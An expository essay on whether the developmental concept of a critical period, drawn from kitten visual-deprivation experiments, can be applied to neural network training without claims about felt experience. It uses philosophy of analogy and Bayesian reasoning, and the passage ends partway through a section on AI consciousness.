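# Using critical periods and other developmental concepts for neural networks without claims about experience

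## What a critical period is, and what network training is

A critical period is a limited stretch of development in which a deficit in input causes impairment that later normal input does not repair. Mitchell and Maurer (2022), in *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited*, trace the idea to embryology, where brief exposure to certain chemicals at the right moment could change the form of the newborn animal. Biologists and psychologists later applied it to how ducklings attach to a parent, to birdsong and to second-language learning in people. More recently, researchers who study artificial neural networks (the trained programs behind image recognition and chatbots) have adopted the term for cases where the timing of bad data seems to matter, such as when a network starts training on blurred pictures.

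### The kitten experiments

The best-studied critical period is in the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that first receives signals from the eyes. In the early 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel, neurophysiologists at Harvard Medical School, began studying how cells there come to respond so selectively. A typical cell fires for a line at one angle but not at others. In his Nobel lecture, *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, Wiesel (1981) said the design of their experiments came partly from a clinical puzzle. Children born with cataracts often still saw badly after a surgeon had removed the clouded lens and corrected the focus, because something behind the eye had gone wrong in the meantime.

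Raising kittens in total darkness proved awkward, so Hubel and Wiesel stitched eyelids shut instead. A closed lid lets through some light but no shapes. They began by closing one eye and keeping the other as a control. Kittens that spent their first three months with one eye shut were blind in that eye when it was opened, and most cells in their visual cortex responded only to the other eye. In a normal cat, by Mitchell and Maurer's account, 84 per cent of these cells respond to either eye. Three months of the same treatment had no effect on an adult cat, though the first report included only one adult.

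When one of a kitten's eyes is closed, signals from the two eyes appear to compete for the same cortical cells, and the open eye takes over those the closed eye cannot hold. If an eye lost its connections merely because it was idle, closing both eyes should harm each about as much as closing one. *Extent of Recovery from the Effects of Visual Deprivation in Kittens* (Wiesel and Hubel, 1965) found less harm than that. After three months with both eyes shut, 73 per cent of cells still responded, and 41 per cent responded normally.

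The same paper also covers the other half of the definition, that later repair fails. Wiesel and Hubel raised seven kittens, six with one eye closed for the first three months and one with both closed. In two of the six, they then only reopened the eye. In the other four, they also closed the good eye, in case the kittens were neglecting the deprived one. They followed the kittens for between 3 and 18 months. The first signs of sight came after two or three weeks, and progress mostly stopped after three or four months. The first kitten could at times follow a large object for a few seconds, but it still bumped into chair legs. Forcing those four to use the deprived eye did not help. In one of them, 45 of 54 recorded cells still responded only to the eye that had been open first, although that eye had been shut for the three months before the recording.

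Wiesel and Hubel had found in other kittens that closing an eye after several months of ordinary two-eyed vision does marked damage. In this case, a late closure did almost no damage to the cortex, because the other eye had already lost its connections. The effect of a deficit at a given age therefore depends partly on what came before it.

Wiesel and Hubel could not say why recovery failed. Lost connections may be unable to re-form properly, or the animals may have been too old by then for their connections to change much. They noted that the two explanations are hard to separate by experiment, because producing the damage takes a month or two and the flexible period may be nearly over by then.

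### When the window closes

Hubel and Wiesel estimated in 1970 that a cat's susceptibility starts near the fourth week, stays high until the sixth to eighth, and disappears around the end of the third month. Mitchell and Maurer point out that the end of that range rests on one animal, whose eye was closed at four months. Hubel and Wiesel examined its cortex only after both eyes had been open for a long time, when some recovery could have taken place. In a later study, closing one eye for three months still had an effect in cats deprived from eight or nine months of age, but no significant effect in cats deprived from twelve. The familiar figure of three months is therefore probably much too short, though even the later figures come from a handful of cats.

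The critical period occurs at different ages in other species. Wiesel described macaque monkeys as most vulnerable in their first six weeks and no longer vulnerable by one and a half to two years. In mice, susceptibility peaks at about four weeks and ends by day 35 to 40, according to the 2025 review *Comparative Neuroplasticity in Frontal‐ and Lateral‐Eyed Mammals With Induced‐Binocular Vision Dysfunction*. Evidence from children who developed dense cataracts at different ages suggests that the window for human visual acuity lasts through roughly the first ten years.

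Giving a critical period a single closing date is a simplification. Before six weeks of age, a few days of eye closure had a substantial effect on the monkeys. After that it took several weeks, and by the second year it took months. An experimenter who tried only short closures would put the end of the period much earlier than one who tried long ones. The date also depends on what one measures. In the cat's visual cortex, cells' preferred direction of movement is fixed by about six weeks, long before the balance between the eyes is. One experiment, which Mitchell and Maurer single out for its elegance, showed both periods in the same kittens. The kittens first saw movement in one direction through one eye, then movement in the opposite direction through the other eye. Most cells ended up responding best to the second eye and to the first direction.

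### Critical and sensitive periods

Plasticity is the capacity of a brain or network to change in response to new input. A sensitive period is a stretch of time in which input has an unusually strong effect, though later learning remains possible. Knudsen (2004), in *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior*, uses "sensitive period" as the broad term and keeps "critical period" for sensitive periods whose effects are irreversible. High plasticity early in life is not enough by itself to make a critical period.

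His example of a sensitive period that is not critical comes from barn owls. A young owl builds a map in its midbrain that links sounds to places, and it uses vision to calibrate the map. If experimenters distort the owl's sight or hearing, the map develops with large errors. The owl can still acquire a normal map as an adult, but only if its sight and hearing return to normal and it lives in a rich enough environment. An experimenter who restored the owl's senses but kept it in a dull cage might have concluded that the damage was permanent.

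The kittens are a less clear case of a critical period than textbook versions suggest. Later experimenters closed the good eye while they reopened the deprived one, as Wiesel and Hubel had done, but started earlier. Nine weeks of this treatment shifted the cortex completely in favour of the previously deprived eye when it began at five weeks of age, but changed nothing when it began at fourteen weeks, so the damage was reversible for a while. In monkeys, the chance of reversal ends well before the risk of damage does, so Mitchell and Maurer treat the periods for damage and recovery separately. They also report that cats deprived from near birth to four months recovered substantial sharpness of vision, and recent work with visually impaired adults suggests that some capacity for recovery may last throughout life.

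None of this rules out a critical period, but whether an effect counts as lasting always depends on which repair was tried, at what age and for how long, and on what was measured afterwards. For example, a cat may regain some acuity while the balance of its cortical cells stays skewed.

### How biology controls the window

Maturation is change in an organism that follows a biological timetable, as opposed to change caused by what it has learned. The timing of the critical period depends on experience as well as maturation. In cats, darkness from birth slows both the rise and the decline in vulnerability, so dark-reared animals remain vulnerable for longer. Stitching both eyelids shut does not have this effect, which suggests that the slowing requires a complete absence of light. Hensch's review *Critical period regulation* (2004) lists regulation by experience, and not simply by age, among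 the general principles of the field, along with competition between inputs and a special role for inhibition.

Inhibition here means nerve cells quietening their neighbours. In the standard account, a critical period opens when one class of inhibitory cells, the parvalbumin cells (named after a protein they contain), has matured enough. In Knudsen's broader account, experience leaves no mark on a circuit until the circuit receives reliable signals, has adequate excitatory and inhibitory connections, and has working molecular machinery for changing connections. The main evidence for the role of inhibition is that researchers can change when the critical period opens. When they gave young animals diazepam, a sedative that strengthens inhibition, it opened early. When they transplanted immature parvalbumin cells into adult mice, a new critical period opened about 34 days later, once the transplanted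 cells had reached the age at which an animal's own cells are thought to open the first one.

The closing of a critical period involves molecular brakes on plasticity. The best known are perineuronal nets, a mesh of proteins and sugars that forms around the parvalbumin cells. *CDKL5 deficiency results in atypical subregion-specific expression of perineuronal nets*, a mouse study, notes that their growth in the visual cortex coincides with the end of the critical period. Interventions provide stronger evidence than this timing. *The Role of Perineuronal Nets in Physiology and Disease*, a review, reports that rearing animals in darkness prevents the nets from forming, and that breaking down one of their main components in adult rats restored the cortex's ability to shift its responses between the eyes. So at least part of the plasticity that the adult brain seems to lack is still present but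 suppressed. There are probably other brakes too. *Astrocyte glucocorticoid receptor signalling restricts neuronal plasticity* points to astrocytes, which are supporting cells in the brain, and describes the factors that restrain early plasticity as poorly understood.

This account of how the critical period opens is now disputed. In *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025) argue that there is no such opening and that vision shapes the cortex as soon as the eyes open. Earlier researchers missed this, they say, because they measured the effect of experience by comparing how strongly each eye drives the cells. In the first week after a kitten or mouse opens its eyes, closing the dominant eye also holds back the weaker eye's responses, so the comparison barely changes and experience seems to have no effect. They also reinterpret the inhibition experiments. The balance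 of excitation and inhibition in mice is the same at eye opening as in the classical critical period, and they think growing inhibition consolidates changes that experience has already made. They add that animals given diazepam do not develop normally, which weakens the claim that the drug merely makes a normal critical period start earlier.

Gorzek and Trachtenberg make a strong case against the old measure, but they describe their alternative interpretation of the transplants as a probable scenario. The closing of the critical period is safer to apply elsewhere than its opening. Both researchers regard closure, and the permanence that follows it, as the critical period's only defining feature.

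### Network training

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image network takes in the brightness values of a picture and outputs a score for each possible label. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the outputs are useless.

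Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing; a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. In its simplest form the rule for a weight *w* is

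*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Engineers rarely leave the learning rate alone for a whole run. They commonly lower it towards the end, so that late steps change the weights less than early ones.

An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. Image networks often train for dozens of epochs or more, and researchers use the epoch as their unit of time, much as a biologist uses weeks of age. Large language models may train on most of their text only once or a few times, so their developers count steps or tokens instead. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights at one point in training. A researcher can start two runs from the same checkpoint and vary only one thing between them, such as whether the pictures are sharp.

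Developers train language models in phases. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Post-training covers the later phases, in which developers shape the model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Fine-tuning means training a network further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It is one of the main tools of post-training, and people outside the original laboratory also use it to adapt models to their own tasks.

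"Early" and "late" therefore have a clear meaning for a network, and so does a deficit in input. It is less clear whether anything in training corresponds to a window. The update rule contains no term for age. The only things that differ from one step to the next are the data, the settings that engineers change on a schedule, and the state in which earlier steps left the network. If late data cannot undo what early data did, one or more of these must be the reason.

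### The question about the term

Phenomenology here means felt experience, or what it is like for a being to undergo something. The evidence for the kitten's critical period came from electrode recordings, stained brain slices and observed behaviour, and the definition of a critical period mentions only input, timing and lasting impairment. Wiesel and Hubel did write that one cat, the leader of about a dozen animals until they switched which of its eyes was closed, became "meek and cowardly" and was still anxious 18 months later. Readers will naturally imagine how that felt, but the finding about the cat's visual cortex doesn't depend on this description.

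Can a researcher use the biological term "critical period" for a network, and if so, in what sense and with what explanation? A network could resemble the kitten only in how timing affects the outcome, or it could show the same pattern for the same reason. Readers can't tell from the term alone which of these a researcher means, and those who know it from child development may assume claims that nobody has tested.

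## Deciding what kind of likeness is claimed

A researcher who writes that a network has a critical period may be claiming a likeness of pattern, cause, mechanism or experience. These claims need different evidence, and good evidence for one may not support another, so it helps to choose one before running any experiment.

### Four kinds of likeness

Likeness of pattern means that the same manipulation at the same relative time has the same kind of effect in both systems. Suppose blurred pictures early in training leave an image network permanently worse at naming objects, while an equally long period of blur late in training does little harm. The network would then match the kitten in this respect. To show this, a researcher needs an early deficit, a late deficit of the same length and a serious attempt at repair after each. They also need a rule for matching epochs to weeks of age, such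 as the share of training completed or the point at which performance stops improving. The same deficit may have a different "age" under each rule.

Likeness of cause means that the shared pattern arises in both systems for the same abstract reason. In kittens, one reason is competition between the eyes, which Wiesel and Hubel tested by closing both at once. Someone who claims that inputs also compete in a network needs a comparable test, such as blurring a network's two inputs separately and together.

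Two systems are alike in mechanism if corresponding parts play the same role in producing the pattern. In animals, the evidence comes from experiments that alter parvalbumin cells and perineuronal nets. Anyone who claims this likeness for a network has to identify the parts that play the same roles and show that changing them has matching effects. They also have to choose a level of description, since the relevant parts could be single weights, whole layers or the training rule. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between levels with a programmer who knows what her code does but not how the processor runs it, since modern processors guess which instructions are coming and run them early.

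Likeness of experience would mean that the deficit feels like something to the network, as it presumably does to the kitten. That claim needs a separate argument about which systems feel anything.

None of these claims entails the next. If an engineer cuts the learning rate almost to zero halfway through a run, early damage will last and late deficits will have little effect, because the later steps barely change the weights. The timing would resemble the kitten's even without competition between inputs. Two inputs could also compete for limited capacity in a network with nothing like an inhibitory cell, so a shared cause does not require a shared mechanism. A complete account of what each part does would still not settle whether the system feels anything.

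A shared mechanism implies a shared pattern, because the definition of a mechanism includes only parts that help produce the pattern. Claims about pattern and claims about cause are both structural analogies. They concern how things relate to one another and involve no claim about shared parts or experience.

### Hesse's three lists

In the simplest form of argument from analogy, a source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target probably has that feature too (*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013). Here the source is the kitten and the target is the network.

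This form of argument allows far too many false conclusions. The philosopher John Norton gives examples in *The Material Theory of Induction*. The dark depressions on the moon look like seas but hold no water, and whales resemble fish in many ways but have no gills. The argument can fail even when the logical structures match exactly. "Has the same colour as" has the same logical structure among swans as "is congruent with" has among line segments, but we can't infer that congruent lines gather in groups because swans of one colour do.

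Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) offered a more demanding account. She listed the features of the two systems in side-by-side columns. Horizontal relations are the similarities and differences between the columns. Vertical relations hold within one column, and Hesse required them to be causal. She also used a classification that goes back to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the two systems' known similarities, the negative analogy of their known differences, and the neutral analogy of features of the source not yet confirmed or ruled out in the target.

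The table applies this to the kitten and an ordinary image network. It is written from the position of someone who knows the kitten experiments and how training works but has not yet tried a deficit on a network.

| List | Kitten's visual cortex | Image network |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Input changes the connections between cells | Input changes the weights |
| Positive | An experimenter can degrade the input for a set time, then restore it | An experimenter can do the same |
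| Positive | The effect of a late deficit depends on the connections that earlier experience left | Each step starts from the weights that earlier steps left |
| Negative | Inhibitory cells and perineuronal nets affect the timing of the window | It has neither, and its update rule has no term for age |
| Negative | Two eyes send signals to the same cells | It usually has a single stream of pictures |
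| Negative | Nobody tells the kitten what it is looking at | The correct label usually comes with each picture |
| Neutral | Later normal sight does not repair the damage from early eye closure | Do sharp pictures repair the damage from early blur? |
| Neutral | Closing both eyes does less harm than disuse alone would predict | With two inputs, does blurring both do less harm than blurring one? |
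| Neutral | Darkness from birth delays the end of the window | Do blank pictures delay it? |
| Neutral | Preferred direction of movement settles long before the balance between the eyes | Do different skills settle at different times? |

A researcher looking for experiments to run should start with the neutral list. As results come in, its entries move to one of the other two lists, and the same entry may end up on different lists for different kinds of network.

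The number of known differences between the two systems matters less than what those differences are. A known difference is a disanalogy only if it bears on the inference being drawn, so the same difference can matter for one claim and not for another. For example, artificial networks lack perineuronal nets. This doesn't undermine a claim that the two systems show a similar pattern, but it rules out the claim that perineuronal nets close the critical period in both. Training a network on a single stream of images is a serious problem for a claim about competition between the eyes. A researcher can remove that problem by building a network with two inputs, but any result then applies to that network and not to ordinary single-input networks.

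Hesse would have rejected an analogy if the two systems differed in an essential property. For example, physicists had modelled heat as a fluid, and she thought the comparison became unacceptable when they learned that heat is not conserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody can tell which properties are essential until they know what conclusion the analogy is meant to support. Hesse also required some observable similarity between the two systems. That rule would exclude useful analogies in mathematics and physics that rest only on shared equations, and it would make almost any comparison between an animal and a neural network hard to justify.

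### Which similarities matter

In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Gentner (1983) argued that people interpret an analogy by mostly dropping the attributes of individual objects and keeping the relations between them. Someone who hears that the hydrogen atom is like the solar system infers that the electron revolves around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow. People also prefer relations that belong to a connected system. They carry over "more massive than" from sun and planet to nucleus and electron because mass helps explain the orbit, but they drop "hotter than" because temperature does not.

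For the kitten, the connected system includes the deficit, its timing, the competing input and the failure of repair. Changing one of these changes what happens to the others. Calling an untrained network an infant merely because it cannot do much yet matches an attribute but none of these relations. Gentner calls this kind of comparison a "mere appearance" match.

But a closer structural match does not always make a better argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which some might take as a sign that simple life could exist on Mars. Antarctica matches present-day Mars more closely than it matches the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, because both are freezing. But cold makes life less likely, so ancient Mars is the better candidate. Similarly, lowering a network's learning rate on a schedule to imitate the ageing cortex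 would make the network more like the kitten, but it would also make it a worse test of competition, because the schedule alone could make early damage permanent.

Gentner meant to describe how people understand analogies, not whether the conclusions they draw are true. In a later article, *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) adds that people must still check the inferences. The mapping has to be consistent, the inference must not contradict what they already know about the target, and it should be relevant to their goal if they have one.

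The philosopher Paul Bartha starts from the vertical relations instead. His book *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) gives two conditions for a good analogical argument, which he restates in *Norton’s material theory of analogy* (2020). The first, prior association, requires a clearly stated connection in the source between the known similarities and the feature that the argument carries over. The second, potential for generalisation, requires that no known difference prevents the same connection from holding in the target. Bartha pictures an advocate presenting the argument to a polite but moderately sceptical critic.

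Suppose the advocate expects that blurring one input of a two-input network early in training will do lasting harm, because the sharp input will take over capacity that both could have used. The prior association is fairly strong, given the kitten experiments. The critic would then ask whether the two inputs share any capacity. If they feed separate parts of the network that meet only at the output, the argument fails.

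Anyone who wanted to apply the opening of the critical period to networks would run into trouble sooner, because Gorzek and Trachtenberg dispute the standard account of that opening in animals. Careful work on networks cannot resolve this dispute.

### Norton's objection

Norton thinks this search for conditions is a mistake. Each improved scheme still leaves some step to intuition, and adding conditions only changes which step. In his view, an analogy is justified by a particular fact about the two systems rather than by a general rule. He calls this the fact of analogy, and investigators have to establish it by studying the systems.

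His simplest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Galileo saw points of light appear ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, then grow and join it, much as the sun lights mountain tops on earth before it reaches the plains. The inference worked because straight rays of sunlight cast shadows in both places. The earth was only a convenient illustration, and a head turning in a room with one lantern would have worked as well.

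Norton's other examples include the Reynolds analogy from engineering. Hot gas flowing through a tube loses both momentum and heat to the walls, and the two losses are roughly proportional:

*f* / 8 = *St*

Here *f* is the friction factor, which measures the loss of momentum, and *St* is the Stanton number, which measures the transfer of heat. Friction is much easier to measure, so engineers use it to predict heat transfer. They learned how far to trust the analogy by taking measurements rather than by listing similarities. It holds approximately for gases in turbulent flow, and fails for liquids and for smooth flow. Researchers could find the limits of a likeness between kittens and networks in the same way, by testing which networks and which deficits show it.

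Bartha agrees that no universal rule exists, but he argues that Norton often has the order wrong, because the fact of analogy may be what investigators are hoping to find. In the nineteenth century, some physicists suspected that atoms emit light much as tuning forks emit sound. They had no independent evidence for a common principle, but the comparison led them to look for whole-number ratios between the frequencies in an atom's spectrum. The idea failed, but Bartha thinks it was reasonable to pursue it until the evidence went against it.

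Bartha's account suits the start of an investigation into networks better than Norton's does. A researcher who has only the kitten experiments knows no fact that covers both systems, such as a general principle that early inputs take up capacity that later inputs cannot recover, but the analogy can still suggest what to test. Once results on networks exist, Norton's standard is the right one. Conclusions about networks should then rest on those results, with the kitten as a convenient illustration, as the earth was for Galileo.

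### The fallacy of matching behaviour

Matching behaviour does not establish a shared mechanism, because something else could have produced the match. Even if a shared mechanism would produce matching behaviour, inferring the mechanism from the match is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin illustrate this with two clocks that look identical from outside, one clockwork and one digital. Both show the time, but you cannot learn how the digital clock works by opening the clockwork one. You might wrongly conclude, for example, that the digital clock needs winding.

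They mainly criticise research that compares networks with human behaviour or brain scans. They find many passages that readers could take to mean that if a network's activity correlates with brain data, the network does what people do. They think the conditional should be reversed, so that if the network does what people do, its activity will correlate with the data. The hypothesis then predicts a correlation, but observing one does not prove the hypothesis.

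Guest and Martin also point out that researchers treat failures differently from successes. A network may label a picture of a panda as a gibbon after someone alters the pixels in a way no person would notice. Researchers tend to say that the network needs different training or some extra component, and seldom conclude that networks are unlike people in general. That may be sensible in a particular case, but a researcher who would explain away every mismatch cannot claim much support from a match.

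Identifying the fallacy does not settle how much evidence a match provides. Scientists seldom offer such arguments as strict deductions, and Guest and Martin accept that a cautious word like "may" can turn one into a claim about probability. They also note that abduction, or reasoning to the best available explanation, has the same logical form as the fallacy. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2023) report in *The neuroconnectionist research programme* that networks have been praised as the best current models of information processing in the brain, but also criticized for what they fail to explain.

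### How much a match is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to work it out. If *M* stands for a shared mechanism and *E* for the result of an experiment, the probability of *M* after seeing *E* is

P(*M* | *E*) = P(*E* | *M*) P(*M*) / [P(*E* | *M*) P(*M*) + P(*E* | not *M*) P(not *M*)]

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher gives a shared mechanism a probability of 0.10 before the experiment. They then plot the network's final performance against the time of the deficit and find that the curve matches the kitten's. If the mechanism is shared, they think a match has a probability of 0.9 rather than 1, because they might have chosen deficits too short to show the effect. If it is not shared, they think the probability is 0.6, because other things, including a falling learning rate, could produce the same curve.

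In 1,000 comparisons like this one, the mechanism would be shared in 100, and 90 of those would give a matching curve. Of the other 900, 540 would also match. Only 90 of the 630 matches would come from the first group, so a match raises the probability of a shared mechanism from 0.10 to only about 0.14.

Now suppose the researcher runs a more discriminating test. They alter the part of the network that supposedly closes the window and check whether the window moves as it does when neuroscientists alter the corresponding part of the cortex. Suppose the expected result has a probability of 0.9 if the mechanism is shared and 0.1 if it is not. Among 1,000 cases, 100 with a shared mechanism and 900 without, each group would give 90 positive results, so a positive result would raise the probability of a shared mechanism from 0.10 to 0.50. This result is no more likely than the earlier one if the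 mechanism is shared, but it is more informative because it is less likely if the mechanism is not shared.

More curves of the same kind are a poor substitute. Raising the probability above 0.50 would take six independent matches at 0.9 against 0.6, and the matches are unlikely to be independent. If a falling learning rate produced the first match, it will probably produce the next five too.

A mismatch is stronger evidence than a match. With the same figures, the curve fails to match in 10 of the 100 cases with a shared mechanism and in 360 of the 900 without one, so a mismatch lowers the probability of a shared mechanism from 0.10 to less than 0.03. Researchers who explain away their mismatches are therefore discarding the more informative result.

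The answer depends heavily on the 0.6, which researchers can partly estimate by training networks that lack the proposed mechanism and counting how often the curve still appears. The starting value of 0.10 is harder to defend, and reasonable people could disagree widely about it.

### What each likeness licenses

Before anyone has run an experiment, the lists can justify testing a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this kind of plausibility, which means only that an idea deserves investigation, from any particular degree of probability. The kitten analogy easily meets this low standard.

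Once experiments have established a likeness of pattern, it supports predictions about similar networks and similar deficits. If early blur does lasting harm in several networks of one type, a developer can reasonably expect the same in another network of that type. But the developer does not know why the harm occurs, and so has little reason to be confident that it will still occur after a change to the training schedule or the kind of data.

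A likeness of cause supports an explanation and predictions about manipulations that nobody has tried. For example, if competition is responsible in both systems, weakening the stronger input should protect the weaker one. A likeness of cause also permits a modest inference about biology. If a network without inhibitory cells showed the pattern through competition, then competition can be enough to produce the pattern without those cells. Competition might still not be the only cause in the kitten, whose inhibitory cells may contribute.

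Only a likeness of mechanism supports detailed inferences from the network back to the animal, such as predicting the effect of altering one part of the cortex from the effect of altering the corresponding part of the network. A neuroscientist would still have to test that prediction, because the cortex has many parts with no counterpart in the network. None of these conclusions requires a claim about what the network or the kitten feels.

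## Whether claims about experience can be left out

A researcher can claim that a network has a critical period without claiming that it feels anything, because the definition does not mention feeling. The definition does include the word "impairment", but for a network this can mean a lower score on a test the experimenter has chosen, such as the share of pictures labelled correctly. The word may suggest harm to welfare because the impairment in animal studies can be blindness, which is bad for a kitten.

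Defining a critical period without mentioning conscious experience doesn't show that experience plays no part in causing it. Conscious sight may affect how a kitten's cortex develops, for example. Even if it does, the cortex and a neural network could still share a pattern. But anyone who claims that they share a cause has to name one, such as competition between inputs, that can be described and tested without mentioning experience.

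### The deletion test

The same reasoning gives a test for any concept borrowed from child development, which is whether its definition is still usable without everything about how things feel. The remaining definition should include some cases and exclude others, and an experiment should be able to show that it does not apply. If almost anything fits it, the concept depended mostly on the feeling, and the borrowed word will mislead people.

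| Concept | Usual meaning | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Critical period | A limited stretch in which a deficit in input causes lasting impairment | All of it |
| Imprinting | A newly hatched bird quickly learns to follow one object, usually its mother, and keeps that preference | Nearly all of it: brief early exposure fixes a lasting preference |
| Attachment | A young child has an emotional bond with a particular carer, who is a source of comfort | The child stays close to one person, especially under threat |
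| Neglect | A carer fails to meet a child's needs | Some input was missing |
| Trauma | A terrifying or overwhelming experience does lasting psychological harm | An extreme input had a lasting effect |

The concept of imprinting works well without claims about experience. A researcher could train a language model on one author first, then on several authors equally, and check whether it still gives the first author's phrasing a higher probability. The result could easily be negative.

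Attachment loses more when claims about experience are left out, although psychologists often measure it through behaviour, for example by watching what a toddler does when a parent leaves the room and comes back. A behavioural definition could apply to a robot built to stay near one person and hurry back at a sudden noise. But it doesn't apply to an ordinary network in training, which has no carer to approach and nothing to flee from.

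Neglect shows that the test has to remove slightly more than feeling. A carer can neglect a sleeping baby who notices nothing, because neglect depends on what the baby needs and what the carer owes it. In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) warn about "thick concepts", which combine description with moral judgement. If we also remove the needs and the duty, all that remains of neglect is missing input, which "deficit" already covers. Someone who talks of "raising" a model reintroduces the duty without having argued for it.

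"Trauma" can easily be used without claims about experience when it means a physical injury, as it does in surgery. But people who call a network traumatised usually mean the psychological sense, and little of that sense remains once those claims are left out. The term would then cover a corrupted batch of data that permanently lowered a network's accuracy, but also dropping a hard drive.

The result of the test depends on the starting definition. A researcher could make "trauma" pass by choosing a definition that already leaves out experience, so the test should start with the definition used in the original field. A concept that passes may still not apply to a particular network, because passing shows only that an experiment could check whether it does.

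### If experience depends on organisation

Functionalists would question whether a claim about structure can ever be neutral about experience, because they hold that a mental state depends on what it does in a system, not on what the system is made of. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) describes the computational version of this view, on which consciousness depends on performing the right kind of computations, whatever hardware performs them. If that is true, showing that a kitten and a network share an organisation is a small step towards showing that they share an experience.

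How large a step depends on how much organisation they share, and a critical period requires very little. Suppose that *a* is some ability, *s* is the quality of the input (1 for normal, 0 for a complete deficit) and *p* is plasticity. At each step, the ability moves towards the quality of the input, and then plasticity falls by a fifth:

*a*(new) = *a*(old) + *p* × [*s* − *a*(old)]

*p*(new) = 0.8 × *p*(old)

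The two equations have a critical period, as a 20-step run starting with *a* at 0 and *p* at 0.5 shows. With normal input throughout, the ability reaches about 0.95. With no input for the first five steps, it ends at 0.56, and even an unlimited number of further normal steps would raise it only to 0.58. With no input for the last five steps, it ends at 0.89, even though no time is left for repair.

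Few functionalists would think that these two lines of arithmetic feel anything. If a system this simple can show the pattern, finding it in a network gives a functionalist almost no reason to think that the network feels anything. The network may have other kinds of organisation that matter to consciousness, but the case for that would rest on its architecture and would be just as strong without a critical period.

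This reply gets weaker as the claimed similarity gets deeper. The equations share only a pattern with the kitten. A researcher who claimed that many parts of a network do the same work as corresponding parts of the cortex would be claiming much more shared organisation, and a functionalist could reasonably ask what else the two share, including experience.

### The associations of words

Even when a word is carefully defined, people may take it to mean something else. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) called misleading program names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is assuming what they were supposed to show. McDermott thought this would mislead many people, above all the programmer. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded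 that it does some part of understanding.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, finds the same habit throughout later AI research. IBM claimed that its Watson program "understands context and nuance in seven languages". Researchers also name tests after the skills they hope to measure, so a high score on a narrow set of questions can lead to headlines that machines read better than people. Mitchell argues that even if experts know such words are shorthand, the public and the press do not, and the words can also shape how experts think without their noticing. Her evidence is a series of quotations, which supports the claim that people talk this way better than it supports her claims about the effects.

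Shevlin and Halina worry about AI researchers borrowing what they call rich psychological concepts, such as awareness, agency and theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others. Psychologists have argued for decades about what evidence would show that a chimpanzee has a theory of mind, and an AI researcher who uses the term should know those standards. Shevlin and Halina don't object to "memory" and "reinforcement", which have separate technical meanings in computing that few people will confuse with the psychological ones, or to "learning", which is broad enough for both fields.

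Shevlin and Halina's example of good practice is ToMnet, a network that Rabinowitz and colleagues trained to predict how simple agents would move around a grid. It passed a standard test of recognising that someone else holds a false belief. Psychologists would say that ToMnet was reading behaviour and not attributing beliefs. Shevlin and Halina think this makes the result more interesting. Psychologists had suspected that behaviour reading alone could pass such tests, but they could not demonstrate it in animals because they never know an animal's full learning history.

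"Critical period" carries fewer associations than "infant network" or "deprived network", since it came from embryology and describes timing. It can pass McDermott's test, which replaces a term with a meaningless label. If the effect were called G0034, an early deficit, a late deficit and a failed repair would still show that the network has it. "Infant network" and "deprived network" would do less well, because once renamed they would add nothing to the description of the experiment. A researcher can keep "critical period" and drop words like these, but that won't protect readers who see only the title from misunderstanding it, which is a real drawback of using the term at all.

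### Whether a plainer phrase would do

A researcher who means only structure could write "lasting effect of early data" to avoid the problem, and often should. Training a network on unusual data first and finding traces of it at the end shows a lasting effect, but it doesn't show a critical period.

But the phrase is too broad to replace "critical period" everywhere. It also applies when early data helps, and when late data has an equally lasting effect. Suppose that ten epochs of blur permanently lower a network's accuracy by five points, whether they come at the start or in the middle of training. Early data would have had a lasting effect, but there would be no critical period. "Critical period" also suggests further experiments from biology that the plain phrase does not, such as degrading both inputs at once or checking whether different skills settle at different times. The term is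 worth using despite its drawbacks once a researcher has compared early deficits with late ones and tried to repair the damage.

Shevlin and Halina raise a third possibility, inventing new words. Machine vision and human vision both sort objects into categories, but they fail in different ways. Small changes to a picture can make a machine mistake a toaster for an emu, while people make more mistakes than machines on some medical scans. A new concept might describe the machine's strengths and weaknesses better than "perception" does. By the same reasoning, if early damage in networks turned out to have causes unlike anything in the cortex, researchers would do better to give it its own name, though they can't choose a good one until they know the cause.

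### Silence and denial

A researcher who says nothing about experience may seem to imply that neural networks have none. This matters because nobody has settled whether AI systems can be conscious, and some people who study the question take the possibility seriously.

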